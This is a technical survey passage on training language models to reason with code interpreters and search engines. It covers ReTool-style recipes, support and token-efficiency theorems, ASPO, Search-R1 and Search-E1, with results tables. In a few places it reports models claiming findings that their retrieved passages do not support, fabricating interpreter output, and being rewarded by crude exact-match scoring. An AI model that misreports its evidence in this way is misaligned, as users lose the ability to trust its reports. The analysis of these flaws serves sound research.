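Besides the loss mask, Bai and colleagues made two changes. The first is when code runs. The usual harness ran a program only when the model wrote the marker that opens the output block, and if the model left the marker out, the attempt ended with the code unrun. Their harness runs the code as soon as the code block is complete. The second change was to raise the number of programs allowed per problem from two to four during training, because a model may fill a large allowance with needless code if it has one from the start.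 Without the first change, the AIME 2024 score fell from 42.3% to 40.2%, and with four programs allowed throughout training it was 40.7%. These differences are about two points on a 30-question test, far smaller than the effect of SimpleTIR's filter.

### A recipe for models that already reason well

ReTool and SimpleTIR started from models that were weak at competition mathematics. By 2026, small open models could solve many competition problems by reasoning at length in text, and giving them an interpreter sometimes made them worse. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested three Qwen3 models on BeyondAIME, a harder set of competition problems. The "Thinking" versions reason at length before answering, while the "Instruct" version does not.

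| Model | Tools off (%) | Tools on (%) | Calls per attempt with tools on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 54.3 | 50.3 | 0.07 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 66.0 | 58.0 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 51.3 | 39.5 | 1.38 |

The larger Thinking model lost eight points although it hardly ever called the interpreter. The changed prompt must have caused the drop, because bad code or misleading output can't explain it. Cheng and colleagues conclude that a prompt offering tools easily disrupts the reasoning of such models, which have no reliable policy for when to use the interpreter. This conclusion describes the problem more than it explains it. They also contrast thinking models with ordinary ones, but in their figures the Instruct model lost the most points.

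One problem asks for the number of different necklaces with 16 red and blue beads and no three adjacent beads of the same color. The larger Thinking model reasoned in text until it arrived at 2420/32, or 75.625, which can't be a number of necklaces. It then made a single call, running a program that used the same wrong assumptions and rounded down, and answered 75. After training with the recipe, the model used code to count the colorings that each rotation and reflection leaves unchanged, and found the correct answer, 88.

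Like ReTool, the recipe from Cheng and colleagues starts by training a student model to imitate a teacher. They considered two teachers, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and MiniMax-M2.7, which both scored 99.2% on AIME 2025 with tools. GPT-OSS-120B used the interpreter on 99.7% of problems, writing short pieces of code (137 tokens on average) that reused earlier results stored in the interpreter's memory. MiniMax-M2.7 used it on 66.4% of problems and wrote programs averaging 325 tokens that started from scratch. Students of GPT-OSS-120B became more accurate than students of MiniMax-M2.7. They made 29.3 calls and wrote 37,200 tokens per problem, compared with 1.2 calls and 68,300 tokens for the other students. As with ToolVision, the way the teacher used tools mattered more than its score. Short programs also suit small models, which can reliably write five lines of code but often not fifty.

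The student learned more from the teacher's traces when they came from problems the teacher solved more often with tools than without. Selecting traces this way raised the student's score on problems from HMMT, a university-run competition, from 69.6% to 75.0%.

Training on tool traces alone left the student dependent on tools. With tools switched off, its score on BeyondAIME fell from 54.3% to 34.1%, and 44% of its attempts hit the length limit. The student kept writing programs, made up their output and reasoned from it as if it were real. In one attempt, it repeated a meaningless line of code more than 1,500 times. A loss mask would not remove this habit, because the model still learns to write code and continue from a result, so it makes one up when none is supplied. Adding text-only solutions to the training set raised this score to 49.0%.

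Cheng and colleagues found that a student model first learns the form of tool use, then its substance, and finally the teacher's quirks. An early version made more than 80 calls in a row, repeating the same error. With the 30-billion-parameter model, reinforcement learning worked when it started after eight rounds through the traces, but collapsed when it started after one or 16. It also collapsed when they used each batch of attempts for four updates instead of one, because by the later updates the model had drifted from the version that made the attempts. The reward depended only on the answer. To encourage tool use, they chose 4,325 problems that are very hard to solve in text alone.

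The results for the two finished models, named TRICE, are as follows:

| Test | Size | Original, tools off (%) | TRICE, tools off (%) | TRICE, tools on (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 4B | 82.5 | 79.2 | 96.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 30B | 88.8 | 89.2 | 99.2 |
| HMMT 2025 | 4B | 68.8 | 71.3 | 86.7 |
| HMMT 2025 | 30B | 75.6 | 81.7 | 92.5 |
| BeyondAIME | 4B | 54.3 | 58.5 | 71.3 |
| BeyondAIME | 30B | 65.9 | 71.0 | 82.5 |

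With tools, the 4B model scores almost twice as high on AIME 2025 as ReTool's 32B model, mostly because it started from a better model. The recipe also preserved the ability to reason without tools, although the 4B model did slightly worse on AIME 2025.

### Which habits go with good code reasoning

In *Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter* (June 2026), Payoungkhamdee, Laosaengpha and colleagues compared three models on symbolic puzzles to find what distinguishes models that reason well with an interpreter. Qwen3-8B solved 66.5%, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 36.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 10.3%. Qwen3-8B used words such as "let", "check" and "wait" far more often than the other two, which the researchers call an extrinsic property. It also more often checked results, worked backward from the goal, and dropped an approach that had failed, which they call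 intrinsic properties. It dropped a failed approach in 44% of its solutions, against 9% and 7% for the others. Because the three models differ in many other ways, the comparison can't show that these habits cause the success, so Payoungkhamdee and colleagues tried to induce them.

Inserting these words to prolong reasoning had mixed effects. Twice per problem, when Qwen3-8B was about to stop reasoning, "let" was inserted to make it continue. This raised its score on optimization puzzles from 20.0% to 23.2% but slightly lowered its score on search puzzles. "Wait" didn't improve Qwen3-8B's score on any of the six kinds of puzzle, and the smaller Qwen3-4B mostly did worse whichever word was inserted.

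Payoungkhamdee and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrite the cold-start traces to include more checking, backtracking, planning and backward reasoning. They then ran ReTool's two stages, with GRPO in place of PPO. Averaged over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500, the final score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 44.7% to 49.5%, and that of a coding version of the same model rose from 51.6% to 52.8%. Qwen3-8B, which already had these habits, fell from 74.0% to 65.6%. Its solutions became shorter than the original model's, and it used "wait", "check" and similar words less often than after ordinary ReTool training. When they repeated the cold start with the base version of Qwen3-8B, which had not had the later training for reasoning, the rewritten traces helped again. The most likely explanation is that the rewritten traces overwrote habits that Qwen3-8B had already learned and that suited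 it better.

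## A proof that an interpreter extends what a model can solve

An interpreter clearly makes a model's calculations more reliable. *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* (Lin and Xu, 2025) makes the stronger claim that an interpreter lets a model solve problems it could not solve in text at all, and offers a mathematical proof and experiments to support it. The argument starts from a pessimistic result about reinforcement learning.

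### The invisible leash

ReTool begins with imitation because reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already does occasionally. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, turned this observation into a theorem about a model's support, which is the set of traces y that the model can generate for a question x with a probability above zero:

supp(p) = { y : p(y | x) > 0 }.

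If q is the model before training and π is the model after it, then supp(π) ⊆ supp(q) by the theorem. Training moves probability among solutions that the model could already produce and adds no new ones. In the idealized case, it multiplies the probability of every correct trace by the same factor. A model that was right 10% of the time may then be right 50% of the time, but the relative frequencies of its correct solutions stay the same.

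Taken literally, the theorem says almost nothing about real models. A language model computes its probabilities with a function called softmax, which never gives exactly zero, so the support of every model contains every possible string. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this and add a threshold ε, for example 10⁻⁴. The empirical support contains only the traces whose probability reaches the threshold:

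supp_ε(p) = { y : p(y | x) ≥ ε }.

Anything below the threshold is so rare that training will probably never sample it. This version is not trivial, but it is only a tendency, because training can lift a rare solution over the threshold. On one set of graph-coloring puzzles, a small model solved none on its first attempt but 90.1% at least once in 4,096 attempts. ProRL, a version of the model trained with reinforcement learning, solved 88.1% on the first attempt. Such gains were the exception: across 13 other test sets, ProRL could still solve 2,400 of the questions the original model could solve, but it lost 163 and gained only 36 new ones.

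### Guessing the output of a black box

Lin and Xu compare two systems built on the same language model, one of which can also call a tool. Their theorem states that for some threshold and some family of problems, the empirical support of the text-only system is a strict subset of the other's:

supp_ε(q_text) ⊂ supp_ε(p_TIR).

The proof uses a random oracle, an idealized black box that returns a random string of m bits for each new input and the same string whenever that input comes up again. Suppose that solving a problem requires the oracle's output for a given input. A model with access to the oracle makes one call, and the harness inserts the string. A model without access has to guess, and it guesses right with probability 2⁻ᵐ. If everything else in the trace y* is equally likely for both, then

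q_text(y*) = p_TIR(y*) · 2⁻ᵐ.

Suppose the system with the tool produces this trace half the time. If the output is 13 bits long, the text-only model produces the trace with probability 0.5/8,192, or about 0.00006, which is already below a threshold of 10⁻⁴. If the output is 256 bits long, as in the common hash function SHA-256, the probability is about 4 × 10⁻⁷⁸.

The calculation is right, but it proves less about Python than it seems to. Lin and Xu present the oracle as an idealization of hash functions such as SHA-256, but a real hash function is a published procedure that a model could in principle work through in text, bit by bit, without guessing. The guessing argument fits a search engine better, because a model can't work out yesterday's news by reasoning. An interpreter's real advantage is that it spares the model from writing out a very long computation, and Lin and Xu treat length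 in a separate theorem.

The example also shows a gain in calculation but not in insight. Both systems must already be able to determine that the problem calls for the oracle's output and how to use it, and the proof assumes that they are equally good at this.

The proof also has a gap. Lin and Xu argue that adding a tool loses no solutions because a model can always decline to use it, so any text solution keeps some probability. That proves inclusion for plain support, where softmax makes it trivial, but the theorem is about empirical support, which requires a probability above a threshold. If a model finds a text solution once in 5,000 attempts, a probability of 0.0002, and the offer of an interpreter makes it write code in 80% of its attempts, the text solution's probability may drop to 0.00004 and fall below the threshold. This could easily happen in practice, since some Qwen3 models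 score lower with tools switched on. The proof still supports the claim that a tool adds some solutions, but it doesn't guarantee that the old ones remain.

With a probability threshold on single traces, hardly any long solution would count as supported, with or without a tool. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a trace of 1,000 tokens has a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁶. The idea makes more sense when applied to final answers, as in the experiments.

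### Ten million cases

The theorem about length is more convincing. Suppose a problem requires checking every number from 1 to 10 million. In Python, that takes a loop of a few dozen tokens:

```python
for n in range(1, 10_000_001):
    check(n)
```

In text, the model has to write out every case. At ten tokens per case, ten million cases take 100 million tokens, a hundred times the context window of Claude Fable 5.2. The text grows in proportion to the number of cases, while the program stays about the same length. Lin and Xu call this difference token efficiency.

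The proof groups traces that solve the problem with the same core algorithm into one strategy. A strategy is in a model's feasible support under a budget of B tokens if the model can produce at least one trace that carries it out within the budget. The prompt, the model's text, the tool calls and the returns all count toward B. The theorem states that a text-only model's feasible support is a strict subset of the feasible support of a model with a tool.

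For every token budget B, there is some problem size at which the text version no longer fits. The theorem is worded as if a single size worked "for any token budget", but no such size exists. At ten tokens per case, a budget of 1 million tokens covers 100,000 cases, and a budget of 100 million covers all 10 million. The proof chooses the size according to the budget, so only the theorem's wording is wrong.

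The more important limit is that the theorem concerns strategies, not problems. A problem is out of a text-only model's reach only if every method of solving it is too long to write out. Writing out every step of a loop that adds the numbers from 1 to 10 million would far exceed any text budget, but a model that knows the formula n(n + 1)/2 gets 50,000,005,000,000 in one line.

The constant length of programs also helps only under certain conditions. One of Lin and Xu's examples is a system of 1,000 equations, which a single call to a numerical library solves. But the system has a million coefficients, which use up the budget with or without a tool if they are in the prompt. The program stays within the budget only if it can read the coefficients from a file or compute them. The budget also doesn't include running time, so a short loop over 2¹⁰⁰ cases fits within it but would never finish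 in practice.

Token counts are a crude measure even of computation. According to *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a pause for a tool call can make the server discard its stored calculations for the text so far, and a long tool output makes every later token take more computation to generate. On length alone, the results in *PruneTIR* (2026) agree with Lin and Xu. Its method retries failed tool calls and, if the failures continue, makes the model reason without tools for a while. The model made fewer calls but used more tokens in total, partly because reasoning without tools takes more of them.

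A later theorem separates tools that add power from tools that only save effort. *When Does Tool Use Increase the Expressive Power of Finite-Precision Recurrent Models?* (Zubić, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies models that read text while keeping a fixed number of bits in memory. If a tool has a fixed number of internal states and a fixed list of commands and replies, a slightly larger model can do without it. Absorbing a tool with 1,024 states takes ten extra bits plus a small constant. But if the tool is an unlimited tape that the model can read and write one symbol at a time, the combined system can carry out any computation that a computer can. The result covers recurrent models, a different design from the one behind most chatbots, and it concerns what a model could do in principle, not what it will learn. In this result, the added power comes from the tool's memory, which the hash example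 doesn't involve.

### The experiments

Lin and Xu trained Qwen3-8B with reinforcement learning and a Python interpreter on 10,000 mathematics problems. They tested it on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and Omni-MATH-512, a set of the 512 hardest olympiad-level problems whose answers a program can check. Each attempt was limited to 16,384 tokens.

Their measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts gives the correct answer. From n attempts of which c are correct, the estimate is

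pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If a model succeeds in 2 of 256 attempts, its pass@1 is 0.8% but its pass@128 is 75%. A small k therefore measures reliability, while a large k comes closer to measuring what the model can solve at all.

| Test | Model | pass@1 (%) | pass@16 (%) | pass@256 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | With interpreter | 78.3 | 90.2 | 96.7 |
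| AIME 2024 | Text only | 63.3 | 83.1 | 90.0 |
| AIME 2025 | With interpreter | 68.4 | 91.2 | 96.7 |
| AIME 2025 | Text only | 51.8 | 76.1 | 86.7 |
| Omni-MATH-512 | With interpreter | 51.3 | 72.3 | 82.0 |
| Omni-MATH-512 | Text only | 35.9 | 55.7 | 68.4 |

The curves never cross. On the two AIME tests, the final gaps are only two and three questions, so most of the evidence comes from Omni-MATH-512. There, the model with the interpreter solved as many problems in eight attempts as the text-only model did in 256. It solved 79 problems that the text-only model never solved, but failed on nine that the text-only model did solve, a small exception to the inclusion in the theorem.

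"Never solved" means not solved in 256 attempts. By a formula from Wu and colleagues, a model that fails all 256 could still have a success rate of up to about 1.2% (at 95% confidence). The token limit probably matters too, because text solutions are longer and reach it more often. The token-efficiency argument predicts this, but a larger limit might therefore close part of the gap.

A more serious weakness is that the gap may reflect training as well as the tool. The model with the interpreter had gone through reinforcement learning. Lin and Xu trained a text-only model in the same way, but they label the text-only model in the pass@k comparison just "Qwen3 8B", the name of the model before training, so they may have used the untrained one.

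Deng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement*, measured the effects of code and training separately. They tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B on both AIME sets in four versions: untrained or trained with reinforcement learning, each with text or with code. Code raised pass@k. Training did not raise it at large k, where the untrained models matched or overtook the trained ones. So the interpreter extends what the model can solve, but it hardly "breaks" the leash, as Lin and Xu put it. A model that trains with an interpreter starts from a wider range of solutions and is then limited to that range.

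Some contrary evidence comes from a model with a search tool. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) gave the model 64 attempts at each of 100 questions that required two searches, the second depending on the result of the first. After reinforcement learning, the model solved five questions it had never solved before and failed one it had previously solved. They conclude that training extended its abilities. But on 100 mathematics problems, which were not part of the training and allowed no tool, the same model gained three and lost three, so a change of this size could easily be noise.

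The size of the gain also depends on the task. On Omni-MATH-512, the text-only model also solved 81% of the problems that Lin and Xu's model solved with tools. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (Guo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports more overlap for two models that answer questions about images and can write code to edit the images. Of the problems that the first model solved with tools, 93.2% were also solved by at least one of two tool-free models. For the second model, the figure was 96.0%.

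### Problems that do not look like calculation

To test whether an interpreter helps only with problems that reduce to running an algorithm, Lin and Xu had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rate the "algorithmic friendliness" of each problem in Omni-MATH-512, given the problem and an outline of its solution. A 5 means a textbook algorithm solves the problem directly, a 3 means computation works after a significant mathematical insight, and a 1 means the problem is too abstract for computation. As expected, the gap between the model with the interpreter and the model without it was widest on problems rated 4 or higher. But even on problems rated 2.5 or lower, the model with the interpreter was about nine points ahead at pass@256.

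The rating is based on the solution that Gemini was shown, and a problem with an abstract solution may also be solvable by brute force. The test checks only the final answer, so a model can pass by trying cases in Python without working out the abstract argument. *Dissecting Tool-Integrated Reasoning* also reports gains outside mathematics, on a benchmark with nine categories of reasoning.

From reading the traces, Lin and Xu describe three ways in which the model uses code. They don't report how common each one is.

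- **Turning an insight into a computation.** One problem concerns polygons inscribed in a circle of radius a + b, with m sides of length a and n sides of length b. For how many pairs (m, n) up to 100 does such a polygon exist with a ≠ b? The model derived an equation by hand and wrote a program that tested all 10,000 pairs for a solution. The program printed 940, which is correct.
- **Exploring and checking.** Another problem asks for the largest constant λ with a certain property of the roots of two cubic polynomials. The model found the candidate √3 by hand, computed the roots for a few other cases, and then completed the argument with algebra.
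- **Handing over tedious calculation.** In a geometry problem, the model planned the solution in text and had Python work through the coordinates, which gave a perimeter of 192.

Lin and Xu regard the first two as new strategies that would not fit in any practical text budget, but their examples do not fully support this. In the polygon problem, the equation has a solution exactly when one of the two numbers is below 6 and the other is above it, so the 2 × 5 × 94 = 940 pairs can be counted without a loop. In the problem about λ, the model found both the candidate and the proof by reasoning in text, and the code added only reassurance. These traces show that an interpreter lets a model solve problems with less insight, which is valuable, but they do not show the model gaining insight.

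### Getting the model to write code earlier

Lin and Xu's model usually did most of its reasoning in text and called the interpreter near the end. They suspected that earlier calls would encourage the model to experiment. So they first added a small bonus to the reward for correct attempts that used code early, but training collapsed.

The cause is GRPO's normalization of the rewards. Suppose four attempts are all correct and first use code after 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 tokens. With a small bonus for using code early, their rewards might be 1.13, 1.04, 0.96 and 0.87. After normalization, the advantages are about +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Subtracting the mean removes the 1 that each attempt earned for a correct answer, and dividing by the standard deviation magnifies the differences in the bonus. Training therefore penalizes the two correct solutions that used code later. Making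 the bonus smaller doesn't help, because the division scales it up again.

Their remedy, Advantage Shaping Policy Optimization (ASPO), leaves the reward alone and adjusts the advantage after normalization. For a correct attempt that contains code, the new advantage is

A′ᵢ = Aᵢ + clip( δ · (pᵢ − p̄) / L̄, −κAᵢ, κAᵢ ).

Here Aᵢ is the ordinary advantage, pᵢ the position of the first code, p̄ the average position among the correct attempts with code, and L̄ their average length. The factor δ is negative, so early code raises the advantage. The clip function limits the adjustment to a fraction κ of Aᵢ, so a correct attempt never gets a negative advantage. If the same four attempts belong to a group of eight in which the others fail, each starts with an advantage of +1. With δ = −2, κ = 0.7 and L̄ = 8,000 tokens, the new advantages are 1.375, 1.125, 0.875 and 0.625. If all eight succeed, every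 Aᵢ is 0 and ASPO changes nothing.

Training remained stable, and the model called the interpreter earlier and more often. On AIME 2025, the first call came after about 1,000 tokens instead of 4,000, the average number of calls rose from 1.3 to 3.3, and nearly every solution used code. On the test's last question, the median number of calls rose from 2 to 13, and a quarter of the attempts included more than 20. Lin and Xu checked many traces by hand and found no meaningless code written just to collect the incentive.

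Accuracy on this test, however, stayed the same, even though the model made more than twice as many calls. Lin and Xu count this as a success because the method changed the model's behavior without harming its results. But they had hoped that earlier code would open up new ways of solving problems, and the unchanged accuracy doesn't show that it did.

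## Search-R1: training a model to search

An interpreter's output follows from the code, and anyone who doubts it can run the code again. Search results can't be checked this way, because repeating the search usually returns the same passages, which were written by strangers and may be out of date or irrelevant. When none of its passages answers the query, a retriever normally returns the few it ranks highest instead of an error message.

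In *Search-R1*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a model to search Wikipedia and published some of its failures. One question asked who won the season of *The Rap Game*, a televised rap contest, in which a contestant cited Lady Leshurr as an influence. The model's first search showed that this was season 2. Its next search, for that season's winner, returned the biography of London Charles, who won season 2 of a different show, *Flavor of Love*. The model wrote that it had found the winner and answered "London Charles". The correct answer was Mani. A reader can see the mistake by reading the retrieved biography, but not just by rerunning the search.

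### From a query to a few passages

Keyword retrieval finds passages that contain the query's words. The standard method, BM25, scores a passage higher the more often those words occur in it, and gives rare words more weight. It misses passages that express the same idea in different words.

Embedding retrieval compares meanings instead. A neural network turns each passage into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The network also turns the query into a vector, and the retriever ranks the passages by the dot product of their vectors with the query's. For example, with vectors of two numbers, a query at (0.6, 0.8) scores 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96 with a passage at (0.8, 0.6), but only 0.6 with a passage at (1, 0).

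Search-R1 uses the embedding model E5 to search a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. For each search, the harness inserts the three best passages, each about 200 tokens long, and cuts the inserted text off at 500 tokens. The trained model's average score across seven question sets was 37.5% with one passage per search, 43.1% with three and 40.0% with five. A single passage often lacks the answer, and retrieving five adds more irrelevant text.

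### The prompt, the loop and the reward

Jin and colleagues prompt the model to reason whenever it gets new information, search if it lacks knowledge, and give only the answer once it needs nothing more. The model writes its reasoning, queries and answer between "think", "search" and "answer" tags, and the harness puts the retrieved passages between "information" tags. The prompt sets no limit on searches, but the harness allows only four actions.

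If the model produces neither a query nor an answer, the harness adds "My action is not correct. Let me rethink." to the trace and lets the model continue. A reader could easily mistake this text for the model's own reasoning.

Unlike ReTool, Search-R1 has no cold start. Reinforcement learning begins directly from Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 or 14 billion parameters. *ReSearch* (2025), which appeared in the same month, also does without example traces. Training in Search-R1 maximizes

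E[ r(x, y) ] − β · D(π_θ ‖ π_ref),

where x is the question, y the trace and r the reward. D measures how far the probabilities of the model in training, π_θ, have moved from those of the original model, π_ref. Its weight β is only 0.001, so it acts as a light brake. The algorithm is PPO by default, and the loss mask excludes the retrieved text.

The reward is 1 if the answer matches the reference answer exactly and 0 otherwise. Such comparisons usually ignore capitalization, punctuation and articles. The roughly 170,000 training questions come from Natural Questions, where one passage usually contains the answer, and HotpotQA, where the model has to combine facts from several passages.

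### A question in two steps

One of the test questions asks for the city and state where the singer behind the women's fragrance "Curious" was born. In shortened form, the trace of the 7-billion-parameter model runs as follows:

| Line | Who wrote it | Text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model, reasoning | I need to find out who the singer is and where she was born. |
| 2 | Model, tool call | Curious fragrance information |
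| 3 | Retriever, inserted by the harness | Curious is a fragrance by Britney Spears for Elizabeth Arden. |
| 4 | Model, reasoning | Now I need Britney Spears's birthplace. |
| 5 | Model, tool call | Britney Spears birthplace |
| 6 | Retriever, inserted by the harness | Spears was born in McComb, Mississippi. |
| 7 | Model, tool call | McComb, Mississippi location |
| 8 | Retriever, inserted by the harness | McComb is a city in Pike County, Mississippi. |
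| 9 | Model, final answer | McComb, Mississippi |

The query in line 5 depends on the name in line 3. A system that searched only once, with the original question, would probably find the page about the fragrance but not the birthplace. A version of the model trained without a search engine named Beyoncé as the singer and answered "Houston".

Jin and colleagues interpret the last search as the model verifying its answer. But the search confirms only that McComb is in Mississippi, which is already in line 6, and it doesn't change the reward.

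### What training added

The usual way to combine a model with a search engine is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The harness searches once, using the question as the query, and puts the passages it finds into the prompt. The table compares Search-R1 with RAG and with two versions of the 7-billion-parameter model that cannot search. Each question in the last four sets requires several facts to answer.

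| Question set | No search, no training (%) | Training without search (%) | RAG, no training (%) | Search-R1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 13.4 | 29.7 | 34.9 | 48.0 |
| TriviaQA | 40.8 | 53.9 | 58.5 | 63.8 |
| PopQA | 14.0 | 20.2 | 39.2 | 45.7 |
| HotpotQA | 18.3 | 24.2 | 29.9 | 43.3 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 25.0 | 27.3 | 23.5 | 38.2 |
| MuSiQue | 3.1 | 8.3 | 5.8 | 19.6 |
| Bamboogle | 12.0 | 29.6 | 20.8 | 43.2 |
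| Average | 18.1 | 27.6 | 30.4 | 43.1 |

Search-R1 beats RAG by about 8 points on the first three sets and by 16 on the other four, where a single search is least likely to be enough. The gain also grows with model size. The best 3-billion-parameter version scored 32.5%, compared with 27.0% for RAG, and the best 14-billion-parameter version scored 47.9%, compared with 28.1%.

Training also teaches the model to phrase its answers the way exact match requires, so part of the gain doesn't come from searching. The untrained 3-billion-parameter model scored 13.4% when it answered directly but only 1.5% with chain of thought, presumably because its longer answers rarely matched the reference word for word. The comparison also lacks a model trained with reinforcement learning to answer from a single search, so we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from searching repeatedly.

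The loss mask matters more for search than it did for code. Without it, the average fell from 43.1% to 34.3% for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 30.3% to 26.2% for the smaller one. Bai and colleagues measured a difference of only 2.6 points with an interpreter. This is likely because search results are longer than program output. A program may print a single number, whereas each search can insert 500 tokens, which would dominate the updates without the mask.

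### Rewards, starting models and search engines

Two months later, Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025) varied the main parts of this design in *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents*.

Jin and colleagues first added a format reward, which gave partial credit for using the tags correctly. In one setting, a well-formed attempt earned 1 if the answer was right and 0.4 if it was wrong, while a malformed attempt earned 0.6 if right and 0 if wrong. This raised the average score of the 3-billion-parameter base model, which has had no training to follow instructions, from 30.3% to 38.9%. The 7-billion-parameter base model improved only from 43.1% to 43.4%. Jin and colleagues write that the format reward consistently helps, but across their 12 combinations of model and algorithm it raised the score in eight and lowered it in four.

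**Retrieval reward.** Next they added a bonus of 0.1 when the model answered wrongly even though the retrieved passages contained the correct answer. The score fell in three of four comparisons, by up to 4.9 points, and rose by 0.3 in the fourth. They conclude that the outcome reward alone teaches the model to write good queries. However, a well-formed attempt with a right answer earned 1 whether or not any passage supported it, so the experiment doesn't show whether rewarding the evidence behind right answers would help.

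Search-R1 training with PPO worked less well when it started from a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had already trained to reason than when it started from the ordinary Qwen model, with scores of 34.4% and 43.4%. With GRPO, the reasoning model's training collapsed and it scored 10.0%. It seldom produced a valid search early in training, so there were few successful searches to reinforce. At 14 billion parameters, the gap between the reasoning and ordinary models with PPO was only 2.7 points.

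The 3-billion-parameter model scored almost as well when trained on 1,000 questions (37.3%) as on 10,000 (38.4%). When trained on a single question, it did not learn to search and scored 14.3%.

The choice of search engine affected both the model's scores and its behavior. One of the four engines returned random passages. Two others used E5, one comparing the query with every passage and the other using a faster, approximate method.

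| Search engine in training and testing | TriviaQA (%) | MuSiQue (%) | Average of seven sets (%) | Searching during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random passages | 49.4 | 5.8 | 24.1 | Soon stops |
| BM25 | 60.7 | 13.7 | 35.2 | Becomes more frequent |
| E5, approximate | 62.1 | 13.7 | 37.9 | Stays moderate |
| E5, exact | 63.8 | 19.6 | 43.0 | Stays moderate |

A trained model can also work with a different search engine. With Google in place of exact E5, the last model in the table improved from 42.4% to 56.0% on Bamboogle and from 26.5% to 60.3% on a sample of SimpleQA. Its score on GPQA's science questions barely changed, from 28.8% to 29.3%. Google searches the current web, so some of the improvement must come from a larger and newer collection rather than from better ranking.

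### What exact match rewards by accident

The model that trained with random passages still answered almost a quarter of all the questions correctly, and about half of the TriviaQA questions. It must have answered them from memory or by guessing. If a model with a working search engine makes a useless search and then gets the answer right in either of these ways, it still earns the full reward, and training reinforces the useless query.

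This weakens the training more for some questions than for others. Suppose a good search leads to the right answer in 90% of attempts. If the model remembers the answer and so gets 80% right even after a bad search, searching well adds only 0.1 to the average reward, compared with 0.85 if it gets 5% right after a bad search. The model therefore learns to search mainly from questions it cannot answer from memory. On the two sets that supply the training questions, the model scored only 23.7% and 21.7% when given random passages, which helps explain why such a crude reward works as well as it does.

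The model can still be rewarded for a badly argued trace. In one example from *Search-R1*, the question is whether Jed Hoyer, a baseball executive, is older than John William Henry II. Two searches about Hoyer returned the same passage about his early career, and the excerpt in the paper contains no date of birth. The model still wrote that it had "found out" that Hoyer was born on December 7, 1973, and correctly answered that Henry is older. The date may appear later in the passage, or the model may have remembered it. Even a random guess between the two men would earn the reward half the time.

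An example from the follow-up study has a similar problem. The question was which American animator's style the film *Delicatessen* follows, and the reference answer is Terry Gilliam. The first search returned a passage stating that the film's North American release was "presented by Terry Gilliam". The second returned a biography of another animator, Joseph Barbera. The model then wrote that it had found the film to be in Gilliam's style, and its answer counted as correct, although the passages connected him only to the film's release.

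Exact-match scoring can also give a well-supported answer no reward. Asked for the title of the rock band Weezer's debut album, the model found a passage explaining that the album is self-titled and often called "The Blue Album". It answered "Weezer", the actual title, but received a reward of 0 because the reference answer was "The Blue Album". Jin and colleagues list this trace among the failures and suggest that irrelevant passages can mislead the model, although it had found the right passage here.

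Long answers almost never match a reference word for word, so the follow-up study used a reward based on the number of words the two share. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way with search scored 50.4% on ASQA, the dataset it was trained on, compared with 43.7% for one trained without search. On ELI5, a set of open-ended questions not used in training, search brought no gain (27.5% compared with 28.0%). Word overlap is an even weaker test than an exact match of whether the retrieved text supports the answer.

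### Search-E1: learning from its own best queries

*Search-E1* (Liang, Ma and Chen, 2026) kept the exact-match reward but added a way to learn which queries worked. It alternates GRPO with self-distillation, in which a model learns from a copy of itself that has extra information.

After each round of GRPO, the model makes five attempts at every question it has just practiced on. From the successful attempts, the method picks the one with the fewest searches and keeps only its queries. A frozen copy of the model, the teacher, sees these queries along with the question. The student, which sees only the question, makes a new attempt. At every token the student writes, training brings its probabilities closer to the teacher's by lowering

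Σᵥ P_teacher(v) · log( P_teacher(v) / P_student(v) ),

where the sum runs over all possible tokens v. Suppose only two words could come next. If the teacher gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 and the student gives them 0.2 and 0.8, the sum is about 0.83. It is 0 when they agree. A cap on each term keeps a few extreme tokens from dominating. The student thus gets a separate signal for every token, unlike in GRPO.

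One of the questions asks when the father of Alexander of Masovia died. After the first round of GRPO, the model's first search showed that the father was Siemowit IV, but its second query was about Alexander again, and it answered with Alexander's own date of death. In a successful attempt from a later round, the model searched first for the father and then for Siemowit's date of death. By the end of training, it made these two searches and answered correctly.

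With the 3-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model, Search-E1 averaged 44.0% on the seven question sets, compared with 42.6% for GRPO alone. Across three runs, the standard deviations were 0.6 and 0.7 points, so the gain is probably real but small. GRPO alone peaked at 42.7% when run for as many steps as the full method. Search-R1 reached only 33.6% with the same starting model and GRPO. Most of that gap did not come from self-distillation, since Liang and colleagues already had 41.5% after their first round of GRPO.

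The best 7-billion-parameter model reached 48.2%. In a separate comparison under equal conditions, Search-E1 reached 48.1% and IG-Search, an earlier method that scores each search by the information it adds, reached 47.8%. That difference is within the variation between runs.

When the teacher was also given the retrieved passages and the final answer, the student's score fell to 42.0%, below that of GRPO alone. A teacher that has the answer has little need to search, and the student learned to search less too, with its searches per question dropping from 2.12 to 1.38. Shuffling the order of the queries lowered the score to 43.1%.

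Over the course of training, the share of searches that returned a passage containing the correct answer rose from 49.1% to 54.3%, while the number of searches hardly changed. The model had learned to write better queries. Some of the remaining searches were still useful, because the first search for a two-step question often has to find something other than the final answer.

### Agentic-R: training the retriever

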